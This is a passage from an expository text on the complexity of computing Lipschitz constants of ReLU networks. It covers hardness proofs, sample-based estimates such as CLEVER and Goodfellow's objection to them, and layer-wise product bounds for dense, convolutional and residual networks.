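Their proof turns a version of that problem into a network. The vertices come in k groups, and the task is to pick one vertex from each group so that an edge joins every two of them. The network has k inputs, one per group, and works as follows:

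- Each vertex gets a whole number as its label. The labels are such that no two different pairs have the same sum.
- Each input has a narrow spike of height 1 at every label in its group. As in network C, each spike takes three ReLU neurons.
- Each pair of inputs has a spike of height 1 wherever the sum of the two inputs equals the sum of the labels at the ends of an edge between those groups.
- The output f is the sum of all these functions.

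Suppose the first group has labels 1 and 2, the second has 4 and 8, and the only edge joins 1 and 8. Then f(1, 8) = 3, because both inputs are labels and their sum, 9, belongs to an edge. But f(1, 4) = 2, because no edge has the sum 5. In general, f has k inputs, however large the graph is, and is the sum of T = k + k(k − 1)/2 functions with values between 0 and 1. The output reaches T if the graph contains a suitable choice of vertices, and otherwise never exceeds T − 1.

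The proof converts the output's height into a slope by adding one more input that shifts all the others together. With this input, the slopes of all T functions add up in a single direction. If a suitable choice exists, the Lipschitz constant is at least 8T², and otherwise it is at most 8T² − 8. For ten groups, T is 55, and these bounds are 24,200 and 24,192. Computing the constant exactly is therefore W[1]-hard even with one hidden layer, and Froese and colleagues prove this for every ℓp norm. However, an estimate within 1% of the constant would not be enough to distinguish the two cases.

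Approximating the constant is also hard once the network has a second hidden layer, which can compute ReLU(f − (T − 1)). If no suitable choice exists, the output is 0 everywhere, so the constant is 0. If one exists, the output is 1 at the corresponding input and falls to 0 when one coordinate moves by 1/8, so the constant is at least 8. An estimate that is correct within any factor, however large, must be 0 in the first case and positive in the second. The argument also works when both constants are positive. Adding 0.001 times the first coordinate to the output makes the constant exactly 0.001 in the first case and at least 7.999 in the second, and replacing 0.001 with a small enough number makes the ratio between them as large as one likes.

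### Is listing the regions the best possible method?

W[1]-hardness does not rule out algorithms much faster than listing the regions, such as one whose exponent grows like √d. Froese and colleagues ruled these out under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. If the hypothesis holds, the exponent for computing the Lipschitz constant has to grow in proportion to d, and listing the regions is essentially optimal.

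The hypothesis is false, as Cook (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted it with an algorithm for such problems whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. The refutation has been formalized in Lean, a proof-checking language. Szeider examined the formal statement in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a weaker bound that is still below every exponential. The optimality result assumed the hypothesis, so it is again an open question whether some method is much faster than listing. The new algorithm has no practical effect because, by Szeider's calculation, it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

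The NP-hardness and W[1]-hardness proofs do not use the hypothesis, so they still hold. They do rely on the conjectures that P ≠ NP and that W[1]-hard problems have no fixed-parameter algorithms, but the refutation does not settle either conjecture.

### Convex networks

The spikes in these proofs need output weights of both signs. In an input-convex network, all weights after the first layer are at least 0, so the network computes a convex function, which cannot have a spike. Finding the lowest point of such a function takes polynomial time, but finding its steepest slope is NP-hard when there are many inputs. The maximum-cut example shows this, because the family of vector sums above is input-convex. Researchers posed the case of few inputs as an open problem at the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory.

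In August 2026, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved that this case is W[1]-hard for the Euclidean norm. Their proof has to force a choice of exactly one item from a list, although the longest sum may use any subset of the vectors. They draw a polygon with its corners on a circle, symmetric about the centre, and use half of its edges as vectors. Starting from one corner, sums of these edges reach every other corner. All remaining subsets give points strictly closer to the centre, so the longest sum must end at a corner. Each pair of opposite corners stands for one item.

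Several polygons, each in its own pair of coordinates, encode several choices. Further coordinates hold a label of length 1 for each item, and the sum of two labels has length 2 only if they are equal. The total reaches its greatest possible length exactly when all the choices agree. The hardness result holds even if each neuron has at most nine nonzero input weights, all integers.

*Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) extends the hardness result to the ℓp norm for every rational p strictly between 1 and ∞. It also reports that an automated AI system had independently proved the Euclidean case, again using points on a circle.

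### A single input and many layers

The constant is easy to compute for a network with one input and one hidden layer, as network C shows. It is harder to compute for deeper networks, because the number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with depth. For example, the tent function g(x) = ReLU(2x) − 2·ReLU(2x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying g twice gives two peaks on this interval, applying it three times gives four, and applying it n times gives 2ⁿ linear pieces with slopes 2ⁿ and −2ⁿ. Thirty layers of two neurons each can therefore produce about a billion pieces.

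Li and colleagues use these pieces to encode the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible from a list, where each clause is a condition such as "A or not B" on n true-or-false variables. They divide the interval into 2ⁿ equal parts, one for each assignment of truth values. For each variable, a subnetwork has a peak of height 1 and slope 2ⁿ⁺¹ on each part where that variable is true, and is 0 elsewhere. The maximum of two such functions represents "or", and the output adds up all the clauses. The steepest slope on each part is 2ⁿ⁺¹ times the number of clauses satisfied there, so the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is 2ⁿ⁺¹ times the largest number of clauses that can be satisfied together. The number of neurons grows only polynomially with the numbers of variables and clauses.

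The constant is hard to approximate within any factor below 22/21 because the logic problem is too. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within about 4.5% of the constant.

Froese and colleagues show that approximating the constant within any fixed factor is hard for deep networks with one input. The first layers of their networks extract k digits from the input, and the later layers use these digits as k separate inputs. Li and colleagues prove a weaker result for more ordinary networks, whose constant is never close to 0 and where the error comes entirely from misjudging how steep the network is.

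Making the layers narrow probably does not help much either. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies the related problem of deciding whether some input between 0 and 1 gives an output that meets a stated condition. This problem is NP-complete for networks with four neurons per layer. It is easy with one neuron per layer because the function then has only polynomially many pieces, which also makes it easy to find the steepest slope.

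### Cases that are easier

All these theorems concern the worst case. If the conjectures behind them hold, no efficient algorithm handles every network, but this doesn't establish that trained networks are among the hard ones. The hard networks in the proofs encode graphs and formulas in carefully placed spikes and labels, and the proofs give no reason to expect such structures from training on ordinary data. Jordan and Dimakis note that the solvers behind their exact method typically run far faster than the worst case. Still, a user has no guarantee in advance that a particular network will be easy.

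Some restrictions on the network guarantee that computing the exact constant is practical. For example, a network with few inputs and few layers has few enough regions to list. With two inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, it has at most 500,501 regions.

The choice of norm can also make the problem easy. When inputs are measured in the ℓ1 norm, the constant of a network with a single output is the largest absolute entry of any gradient. For the sums of vectors above, we can find it by adding up the positive and negative entries separately in each coordinate and taking the largest total in absolute value. In the example with three vectors, this is 1 + 3 = 4, from the second coordinate. Froese and colleagues extend this method to input-convex networks of any depth, using two linear programs per input coordinate, or 1,568 for a 784-pixel image. With the ℓ∞ norm, their method needs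 one linear program for every combination of signs, or 2^d for d input coordinates, which is practical only for small d.

The Euclidean norm has no such finite list of directions, but a list of well-spaced directions gives an approximate answer for the same sums of vectors. If a unit vector v makes an angle θ with the direction of the longest sum, then f(v) is between R·cos θ and R. In the plane, every direction is within 8 degrees of one of 23 evenly spaced directions, and cos 8° is above 0.99. The largest value of f among the 23 is therefore between 0.99R and R, however many neurons there are. These evaluations give an upper bound on R as well as a lower one because we know the form of f.

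In d dimensions, the number of directions needed for a relative error ε grows roughly like (1/ε)^((d−1)/2), so the approximation is fixed-parameter tractable in d for any fixed ε. But Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that the power of 1/ε must depend on d unless W[1]-hard problems have fixed-parameter algorithms. In their hard examples, the two cases to distinguish differ by a relative amount that shrinks only polynomially, so an approximation algorithm with a fixed power of 1/ε could tell them apart.

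A local Lipschitz constant can be easy to compute when few neurons can switch on or off within the region. Suppose a neuron's input is 2 at the centre of a small box and can change by at most 0.5 inside it. Then the neuron is on throughout the box. If similar checks show that every neuron stays on or stays off, the network is affine on the box, and the norm of its Jacobian there is the exact local constant. If ten neurons might still switch, there are at most 1,024 activation patterns to examine. However, many neurons can switch even in a small region. A network without biases satisfies f(λx) = λf(x) for every λ ≥ 0, so its linear regions all extend outwards from the origin, and every ball around the origin meets all of them. Computing the constant on such a ball is therefore as hard as computing the global one.

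## Estimating the constant from samples

When a network has too many linear regions to list, one can evaluate it at many inputs and keep the largest rate of change, measured as a difference quotient or the norm of a Jacobian. In exact arithmetic neither can exceed the constant, so the largest value found is a lower bound. The methods below differ in how much computation they need and in how far below the constant their estimates tend to fall.

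### Random pairs

The simplest method draws N inputs from the region, evaluates the network once at each, and takes the largest difference quotient among the N(N − 1)/2 pairs. A thousand evaluations give 499,500 quotients. The method needs no derivatives, so it also works for a physical system that we can only measure. The quotient is 1 for every pair with network B, and for every pair on the same side of zero with network A.

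Measurement errors can push a quotient above the true constant. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) corrects for this by subtracting 2e from the difference in outputs before dividing, where e is the largest possible error in each value. For the two inputs 0.001 apart whose labels are wrong by +0.1 and −0.1, the raw quotient is 200 and the corrected one is 0.

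With many inputs, random pairs can underestimate the constant even when the function's slope is the same everywhere. For example, the function that returns the first of 784 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, has a Euclidean constant of 1. Two random images lie about 11.4 apart, but their first pixels differ by 1/3 on average and never by more than 1. A typical quotient is therefore about 0.03, and hardly any exceeds 0.1.

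Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, prove a bound for every function with Lipschitz constant k on the unit cube in d dimensions. If the difference in the function's values at two random points is divided by the distance between them, the probability that the quotient exceeds tk is at most 5·exp(−cdt²), for a fixed number c. Large quotients become rare as d increases because the distance between random points grows like √d, while the difference in the function's values typically does not grow. Since n points form fewer than n²/2 pairs, the number of points needed to find a quotient of even k/2 grows exponentially with d.

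When the second input is very close to the first, the quotient is roughly the component of the gradient along the step. In 784 dimensions, a random step typically makes that component only about 1/28 of the gradient's length, so choosing nearby inputs does not solve the problem.

### Gradients at random inputs

Computing the gradient finds the steepest direction directly. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for differentiating a network, works backwards from the output and computes all 784 partial derivatives with about as much computation as a few evaluations. For a network with m outputs, the full Jacobian takes m backward passes, and its norm must then be computed. A single gradient gives an estimate of exactly 1 for the first-pixel function, and the first sample also gives 1 for networks A and B.

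A random input almost never falls exactly on a kink. *Stochastic Sample Approximations* (2025) allows for kinks by sampling the Clarke subdifferential. At a kink, this set contains the gradients of the adjoining pieces and all their weighted averages. For |x| at 0, it is the interval from −1 to 1. The method uses the largest value it samples as its estimate.

Gradient sampling works well when the steepest region is large. In the example with three vectors, whose constant is √20, the steepest region contains a quarter of all directions. A sample of twenty random gradients includes at least one from that region with probability 99.7%.

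### Gradient ascent

Random sampling chooses each input without using the results from earlier ones, whereas gradient ascent starts at a random input and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that increases the Jacobian norm fastest. Each step requires differentiating a derivative, which takes several times as much computation as an ordinary gradient. The largest norm found is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant as long as the search stays inside the region. With a smooth activation function, the norm increases until the search reaches a local maximum, but with ReLU the search stalls at once because the Jacobian is constant within each linear region, so no small step changes its norm.

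One can instead move both inputs of a pair to increase their difference quotient. With one input variable and x < y, let Q = (f(y) − f(x))/(y − x). Its derivative with respect to y is

(f′(y) − Q)/(y − x)

so moving y to the right raises Q whenever the slope at y is greater than Q. On network A, the pair −0.5 and 1 starts with Q = 1/3. The ascent pushes y outwards and x towards zero, and once x has crossed zero, Q is 1. On network C, however, the pair 0.2 and 0.3 starts with Q = 1 and has slope 1 at both ends. The derivatives are zero and the search stops, although there is a slope of 1001 near 0.5.

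A search that moves from one linear region to a steeper neighbour can also miss the steepest region. In the three-vector example, a search that starts where only the third neuron is on, which is a quarter of all directions, gets stuck at 3.61, just as adding one vector at a time did. The usual remedy is to restart from many random inputs, which works if one of them lands near the steepest region.

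### The probability of missing a steep region

On network C, the spike occupies one millionth of the interval from 0 to 1. The probability that 100,000 uniform gradient samples all miss it is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 0.90. When they all miss, the estimate is 1, although the constant is 1001. It takes 4.6 million samples to have a 99% chance of hitting the spike. Separate random pairs do far worse, since only about one pair in 1.5 billion has a quotient above 2.

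Suppose a function on the d-dimensional unit cube is steep only inside a smaller cube of side δ. The smaller cube fills a fraction δ^d of the volume, so the probability that N samples all miss it is (1 − δ^d)^N, or about exp(−Nδ^d) when δ^d is small. The table gives the number of samples needed for a 99% chance that at least one lands in the smaller cube.

| Dimension d | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
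| 1 | 44 | 2 |
| 2 | 459 | 3 |
| 10 | 4.6 × 10¹⁰ | 11 |
| 784 | 4.6 × 10⁷⁸⁴ | 3.4 × 10³⁶ |

For a 784-pixel image, uniform sampling would almost certainly miss a cube where the network is steep, even if the cube spans 90% of every pixel's range. A trained network may be steep elsewhere too. If steep regions fill much of the input space, a few samples will find one, but we can't tell from the samples alone which case holds.

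A sample does limit the share of inputs that are steeper than anything found. If N is at least (1/ε)·ln(1/p), then that share is below ε with probability at least 1 − p. For example, if 100,000 sampled gradients are no steeper than 1, then with 99% confidence fewer than 0.005% of inputs have a steeper slope. This is true of network C. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation* uses a bound of this form and concludes that its estimate is close to the true constant, but this does not follow, because the bound does not limit how steep the remaining inputs are. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) proposes an average slope as a measure of how hard a function is to learn, but an average does not limit the slope at the worst input.

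### Guarantees on the number of samples

With assumptions about the function, one can prove that the largest quotient approaches the constant. Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, give such a theorem for n uniform samples of a function with constant L. For every sufficiently small τ, some pair has a quotient of at least (1 − τ)L − C₀τ, except with probability at most

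3·exp(−nκτ^(2d−1))

The theorem assumes that the function is twice continuously differentiable and reaches its maximum steepness within the convex hull of the samples. The number κ depends on the dimension, and C₀ depends on how sharply the function curves.

The exponent 2d − 1 comes from the geometry near the steepest point. Measuring the slope there requires a sample on each side of the point, roughly in line with the gradient. Each sample must fall in a cone of length about τ and width about τ², whose volume is proportional to τ · (τ²)^(d−1) = τ^(2d−1). Ignoring the unknown κ, τ = 0.1 requires on the order of 1,000 samples in two dimensions and 10¹⁹ in ten.

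ReLU networks are not twice differentiable, so the theorem does not cover them. A version of network C with slightly rounded corners would satisfy the smoothness condition, but a "sufficiently small" τ would then have to be smaller than the width of the spike, which the user does not know.

Malherbe and Vayatis avoid the smoothness assumption. They round the largest quotient up to the next value on a fixed grid, such as the powers of 2. After n uniform samples, the rounded value is at least the true constant with probability at least 1 − (1 − Γ)^⌊n/2⌋, where Γ is the probability that a random pair has a quotient above the largest grid value below the constant. For network C, that grid value is 512, and Γ is about 10⁻¹². The guaranteed probability therefore stays near zero until n reaches about a trillion, although comparing all pairs would usually find the spike after a few million samples.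 More importantly, nobody can compute Γ without knowing where the function is steep.

*On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning* (Huang, 2023) reports that few methods for estimating the constant come with any guarantee of convergence. *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) proves lower bounds on the number of samples that any method needs, and gives a least-squares method that achieves the optimal rate. This rate describes how the error shrinks as the number of samples grows, but a finite sample of an arbitrary function still gives no upper bound on the constant.

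### Why an upper bound needs an assumption

A fixed set of samples can always miss a steep bump between them. Malherbe and Vayatis show that choosing inputs at random or based on earlier results does not help in the similar task of finding a function's maximum. For any algorithm and any number of evaluations, there are Lipschitz functions on which the algorithm misses the maximum by an arbitrarily large amount, with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

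The same reasoning applies to slopes. If the algorithm runs for n steps on the zero function and the region is divided into 100n cells, the probability of visiting a cell, averaged over all cells, is at most 1/100. At least one cell is therefore visited with probability at most 1/100. A second function can have a steep bump in that cell and be 0 everywhere else. The algorithm behaves the same on both functions until it enters the cell, because every value it queries before then is 0. It therefore misses the bump with probability at least 99%, however steep the bump is. Gradient queries do not change the argument, since the gradient is also 0 outside the cell.

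Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, reaches the same conclusion for noisy simulations, that one can estimate only a lower confidence bound on the constant unless one samples every input. Keslin's bound is the smallest Lipschitz constant a function can have while fitting the measurements to within their expected error. It approaches the true constant as the number of sampled inputs grows.

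Sampled gradients can give an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant if the function's curvature is bounded. If the gradient is proven to have Lipschitz constant at most β, and every input in a convex region lies within a distance r of a sampled one, then the gradient's norm anywhere in the region is at most the largest sampled norm plus βr. With β = 10 and r = 0.01, βr is 0.1. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz calculate how many evaluations are needed to find and certify the maximum of a Lipschitz function f of d variables to within ε. The number is nearly proportional to the integral of 1/(max f − f(x) + ε)^d over the region, because areas where f is far below its maximum take few evaluations to rule out. But β has to come from the network's weights or other knowledge, and a ReLU network whose gradient jumps between linear regions has no finite β.

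### Extrapolating beyond the largest sample

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate how far the true maximum lies above the sampled one. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns the maximum of a batch of independent random numbers. If this maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a limiting distribution as the batch grows, and the limit is not concentrated on a single value, then the limit belongs to one of three families. In one of them, the reverse Weibull family, the values have a finite upper end point a:

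P(maximum ≤ y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a

The number b sets the scale and c sets the shape near the end point.

For example, the function x²/2 on the interval from 0 to 1 has slope x, so the slope at a random input is uniform between 0 and 1. In batches of 1,000 samples, the largest slope averages about 0.999, with a standard deviation of about 0.001. Here c is 1, and the average distance to the end point equals the standard deviation. Adding the standard deviation to the average largest slope gives 1.000, the correct constant, although no sample reached it.

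In 1996, Wood and Zhang applied this idea to the Lipschitz constant of functions of one variable. They drew many batches of random pairs of points and kept the largest difference quotient from each batch. They then fitted a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima and took its end point as the estimate.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced the quotients with gradient norms. Their method, CLEVER, estimates how far one must move a given image to change its class to a chosen rival:

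1. Draw 1,024 random inputs from a ball around the image, compute the norm of the margin's gradient at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this for 500 batches, which takes 512,000 gradients in all.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and use its end point as the margin's local Lipschitz constant.
4. Divide the margin at the image by this constant. The result, capped at the radius of the ball, is the CLEVER score.

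A score computed from the true constant would be a certified radius. To test scores computed from the estimate, Weng and colleagues compared them with the distances to adversarial examples found by two attack algorithms. If an attack succeeds at a distance smaller than the score, the score is not a safe radius. With Euclidean distance and the stronger attack, this happened for at most 4% of images on two ImageNet classifiers, MobileNet and ResNet-50. On a third, Inception-v3, it happened for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class, though the scores exceeded the attack distances by fairly small amounts.

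The same experiments confirm that random pairs work poorly in high dimensions. On a convolutional network for handwritten digits, with the least likely class as the target, the attack changed the class at an average distance of 2.4. CLEVER gave an average of 1.3. Wood and Zhang's method gave 9.9 because its quotients were far too small.

### Does the theory fit ReLU networks?

The theorem requires a limiting distribution that is not concentrated on one value, and a ReLU network does not meet this condition. Its gradient takes finitely many values in the ball. Let M be the largest gradient norm, and suppose the regions where it occurs fill a share s of the ball. The maximum over a batch of N samples is exactly M with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N, which tends to 1 as N grows, so no rescaling can turn the maximum's distribution into a reverse Weibull distribution.

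In practice, a large network may have so many regions that 1,024 samples rarely repeat a gradient, and the batch maxima then look continuous. Weng and colleagues tested the fit statistically, and for nearly all images the test did not reject the reverse Weibull distribution. But the test compares the curve only with the sampled maxima, so it cannot check whether the curve's end point agrees with the slope of a steeper region that no sample entered.

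Network C shows how the extrapolation can fail. With 512,000 uniform samples between 0 and 1, there is a 60% chance that every gradient, and so every batch maximum, equals 1. The maxima then do not vary, so they are no evidence that the end point is above 1. If one sample hits the spike, one maximum is about 1,000 and the other 499 are 1, and no reverse Weibull curve fits those values. The raw maximum would then be the better estimate.

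### Goodfellow's objection

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and constructs a counterexample. A staircase function h rounds each pixel up to one of 255 levels before the image is passed to any vulnerable classifier g. The resulting classifier g(h(x)) has almost the same adversarial examples as g, but its gradient is zero at almost every input because h is flat between its jumps. CLEVER therefore gives it the highest possible score, as if it were constant.

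A function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant, so Goodfellow replaces the jumps with steep ramps. Random samples still miss the ramps if they are narrow enough. For images, the ramps have to be extremely narrow, because a single pixel on a ramp gives a nonzero gradient. With 784 pixels and 512,000 samples, the ramps must fill less than about 3 parts in 10 billion of each pixel's range for the samples to have a 90% chance of missing them all, which makes the slope of the ramps several billion.

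Goodfellow adds that similar failures can occur by accident. A sigmoid neuron's output levels off for large inputs and can become so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. This is an example of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become useless for finding adversarial examples that still exist. CLEVER does not detect when this happens.

Someone who knows about the staircase can remove it before computing the score, as Goodfellow acknowledges. *On Extensions of CLEVER*, also from 2018 and by the CLEVER team, takes a similar approach, replacing such a step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. This deals with masking that the user has identified, but it does not make the fitted end point an upper bound, which was Goodfellow's more general point.

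### Estimates in place of bounds

Despite these problems, control researchers still propose fitted estimates where a guarantee requires an upper bound. Chakrabarty and colleagues collect difference quotients from recorded data, fit a smooth density curve to them, and take the largest value at which the curve is still above a small threshold. The smoothing extends the curve beyond the largest quotient. In tests on five functions of one variable, with at least 100 samples, the estimates always exceeded the true constant. For x − x³/3 between −1 and 1, whose constant is 1, the average estimate was 1.018. Their controller is guaranteed to be safe if the estimate is too high but not if it is too low, and their sampling theorem does not rule out a low estimate.

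Methods that use upper and lower cones to predict values from data face the same difficulty. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023) note in *Lipschitz Interpolation* that the worst-case guarantees hold when the chosen L is at least the true constant. For a version that estimates L from the data, they prove that the predictions converge to the target as the data fill the region, but this result gives no guarantee for a finite data set.

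A recent example comes from safe exploration, in which a robot learns about its surroundings without violating a safety constraint. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, start with a set of possible outcomes for each action. After each round of safe actions, their algorithm discards outcomes of other actions that would require the system to change faster than L allows. If L is too small, the algorithm may discard the true outcome and classify a dangerous action as safe. They state that L must be at least the true constant, but when the constant is unknown they suggest Wood and Zhang's fit, which can underestimate it.

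Their experiments use preset values of L instead of the fit. In one task the true constant is 1.73. With L = 1.73 or 1.90, the algorithm eventually explored every safe action. With L = 2.00, only 16% too high, it explored about 1% of them. A large safety margin would therefore have made the method useless in this task. The data also come only from actions already known to be safe, so the fit uses no observations from other regions, where the system may be steepest.

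## Multiplying the layer norms

An estimate from samples can always be too low, so a guarantee has to come from the weights. The simplest one bounds each layer separately and multiplies the results. Suppose a network first applies f and then g, and write Lip for the Lipschitz constant. If two inputs lie a distance r apart, f sends them to points at most Lip(f)·r apart, and g can increase that distance by a factor of at most Lip(g). Therefore

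Lip(g ∘ f) ≤ Lip(g) · Lip(f)

where g ∘ f means f followed by g. The same norm must measure the outputs of f and the inputs of g. For a network with weight matrices W₁, …, W_K and activation functions with constant 1, applying this rule to every layer gives the product bound:

‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖

Scaman and Virmaux trace it to a 2014 paper on adversarial examples by Szegedy and colleagues.

In networks A and B, the first weight matrix is a column with entries 1 and −1, which has spectral norm √2. The second is a row with entries 1 and 1 in network A, and 1 and −1 in network B. Its spectral norm is also √2 in both cases, so both networks get a product bound of 2, although their true constant is 1. The bound is still 2 with the ℓ1 norm, where the factors are 2 and 1, and with the ℓ∞ norm, where they are 1 and 2. For network C, the Euclidean product bound is about 5,477, and the true constant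 is 1,001.

The bound is usually exact for a single layer. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for almost every square weight matrix followed by an activation function. The bound is exact in these cases because some input puts all the neurons at their steepest point at once. With a second weight matrix, the bound can be too large by any factor.

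### The norm of each layer

In a dense layer, every neuron receives every input, and the software stores the weight matrix explicitly. A singular value decomposition factors this matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect, and Σ is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries, the singular values, are stretching factors. The largest singular value is the spectral norm.

For large matrices, the power method takes less computation. It starts with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with WᵀWv, rescaled to length 1. For the matrix that stretches the two coordinates by 3 and 0.5, each step multiplies the ratio of the first coordinate to the second by 36, so v soon points in the direction of greatest stretch. Scaman and Virmaux obtain WᵀWv by differentiating half the squared length of Wv, so they don't need to write out the matrix. The estimate ‖Wv‖ approaches the norm from below,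 so stopping early gives a value that is too small.

*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) uses Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm. In the example it is 3.041. The singular values of WᵀW are the squares of those of W, so the square root of the Frobenius norm of WᵀW is also an upper bound, and a much closer one, at 3.0006. Each further squaring tightens the bound.

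A convolutional layer applies the same small array of weights, the kernel, at every position in an image. The layer is a linear map, but its full matrix is far larger than the kernel. With 64 channels (numbers per pixel) on a 32 × 32 image, the matrix has 65,536 rows and columns, while a 3 × 3 kernel has only 36,864 weights. The layer's norm also differs from the kernel's. For example, the kernel (1, 1, 1) adds each pixel in a row to its two neighbours. As a vector, this kernel has length √3, about 1.73, but the layer turns a row of ones into a row of threes, at least away from the edges.

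The norm also depends on how the layer pads the edges of the row. With circular padding, the last pixel is a neighbour of the first, and the norm is exactly 3. With zero padding, the layer treats everything beyond the edges as 0, and the norm is 2.62 for four pixels and 2.99 for 32. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) also finds in practice that the difference between the two paddings shrinks as the image grows, and that it increases with the size of the kernel.

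Circular padding makes the norm easy to compute, because the layer turns a wave into a wave of the same frequency, multiplied by a fixed factor. For the kernel (1, 1, 1), the factor at frequency ω is 1 + 2·cos ω, which is largest at ω = 0. With several channels, each frequency has a small matrix instead of a single factor, and the layer's norm is the largest spectral norm among these matrices. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) gives two lines of code that compute all of these spectral norms. In the example with 64 channels, 1,024 matrices of size 64 × 64 replace the huge matrix.

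Most image networks use zero padding, however, and the norm computed for circular padding can be too small for them. The kernel (1, −1, 1) on three pixels has norm 2 with circular padding but 2.41 with zero padding. Delattre and colleagues therefore also give a version of Gram iteration for zero padding, which repeatedly convolves the kernel with itself. Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, prove a bound that holds for both paddings and does not depend on the image size. They treat the kernel as a four-dimensional array and multiply the array's spectral norm by √(hw), where h and w are the kernel's height and width. The bound is at most √(hw) times the true norm, or 3 times for a 3 × 3 kernel. But the iterative method that computes the array's norm can stop at a local maximum, so they recommend several restarts.

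The activation functions also contribute factors. ReLU and tanh have constant 1, but Luo and colleagues show that the sigmoid's constant is 1/4, where earlier work had used 1. This error was harmless because it only made the bounds larger. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, has a constant of about 1.13, and leaving out that factor in a network with ten GELU layers would make the bound 3.4 times too small. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window of an image, has constant 1 if the windows do not overlap. If one pixel lies in four windows, raising it can raise all four outputs by the same amount, so the Euclidean constant is 2.

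### Residual connections

Many deep networks consist of residual blocks, which add their input to the output of a few layers φ, giving x + φ(x). The change in a sum is at most the sum of the changes, so a block's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 + Lip(φ). This bound can be too large because changes in φ(x) may partly or fully cancel changes in x. For example, the block x − ReLU(x) equals x for negative inputs and 0 for positive ones, so its constant is 1, while the bound is 2.

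Luo and colleagues extend the rule to any loop-free network whose connections split and rejoin. They multiply the constants along each path from input to output and add up the products. Ten residual blocks with Lip(φ) = 1 have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, because the signal can pass through φ or skip it in each block. Each path contributes 1, so the bound is 1,024. Their second bound, which they describe as significantly tighter, multiplies the bounds of successive blocks. It also gives 1,024 here, because multiplying out the ten factors (1 + 1) produces the same sum over paths. It is tighter only if another method supplies a better bound for some block.

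### Neurons that are never on together

Once the layer norms are correct, any remaining looseness comes from multiplying them. Kuang and colleagues give an extreme example with two neurons in a row:

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y)

The product bound is 10⁶, but the true constant is 0. Since y is never negative, the second neuron is never on and z is always 0.

It can be hard to tell whether this happens in a larger network. Let u be the output of some earlier part of the network, and consider 10⁶·ReLU(1 − ReLU(u)). This expression is constant for u below 0 and for u above 1, but has slope −10⁶ in between. The network can therefore be extremely steep or completely flat here, depending on whether u ever takes a value between 0 and 1. Checking this requires the exact range of u, which is itself hard to compute.

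Two neurons may each switch on at some inputs but never at the same input. In network B, at most one neuron is on at any input, but the weight matrices don't show this, so the product bound allows for both neurons being on at once.

Biases often determine which neurons are on together, but the product bound ignores them. Kuang and colleagues consider an even number d of ReLU neurons that all receive the same input x, with output weights that alternate between −1 and 1. Both weight matrices have norm √d, so the product bound is d. If every bias is 1, the neurons cancel in pairs and the Lipschitz constant is 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, the neurons with negative output weights switch on at x = −1 and the others at x = 1. The slope between these points is −d/2, so the constant is d/2. With 100 neurons, the product bound is 100 in both cases, but the constant is 0 in the first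 and 50 in the second. Any upper bound that ignores biases must therefore be at least 50 for both networks.

### Rescaling the neurons

The product bound can also change when the function does not. For any λ > 0, ReLU(λx) = λ·ReLU(x). One can therefore multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by λ and divide its outgoing weights by λ without changing any output of the network. In network A, rescaling the first neuron gives

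(1/λ)·ReLU(λx) + ReLU(−x)

which is still |x|. The norms of the two layers are now √(λ² + 1) and √(1 + 1/λ²), and their product is λ + 1/λ. With λ = 1000, the bound is slightly above 1000, and a larger λ makes it as large as one likes. Kuang and colleagues prove that the same is possible for any ReLU network.

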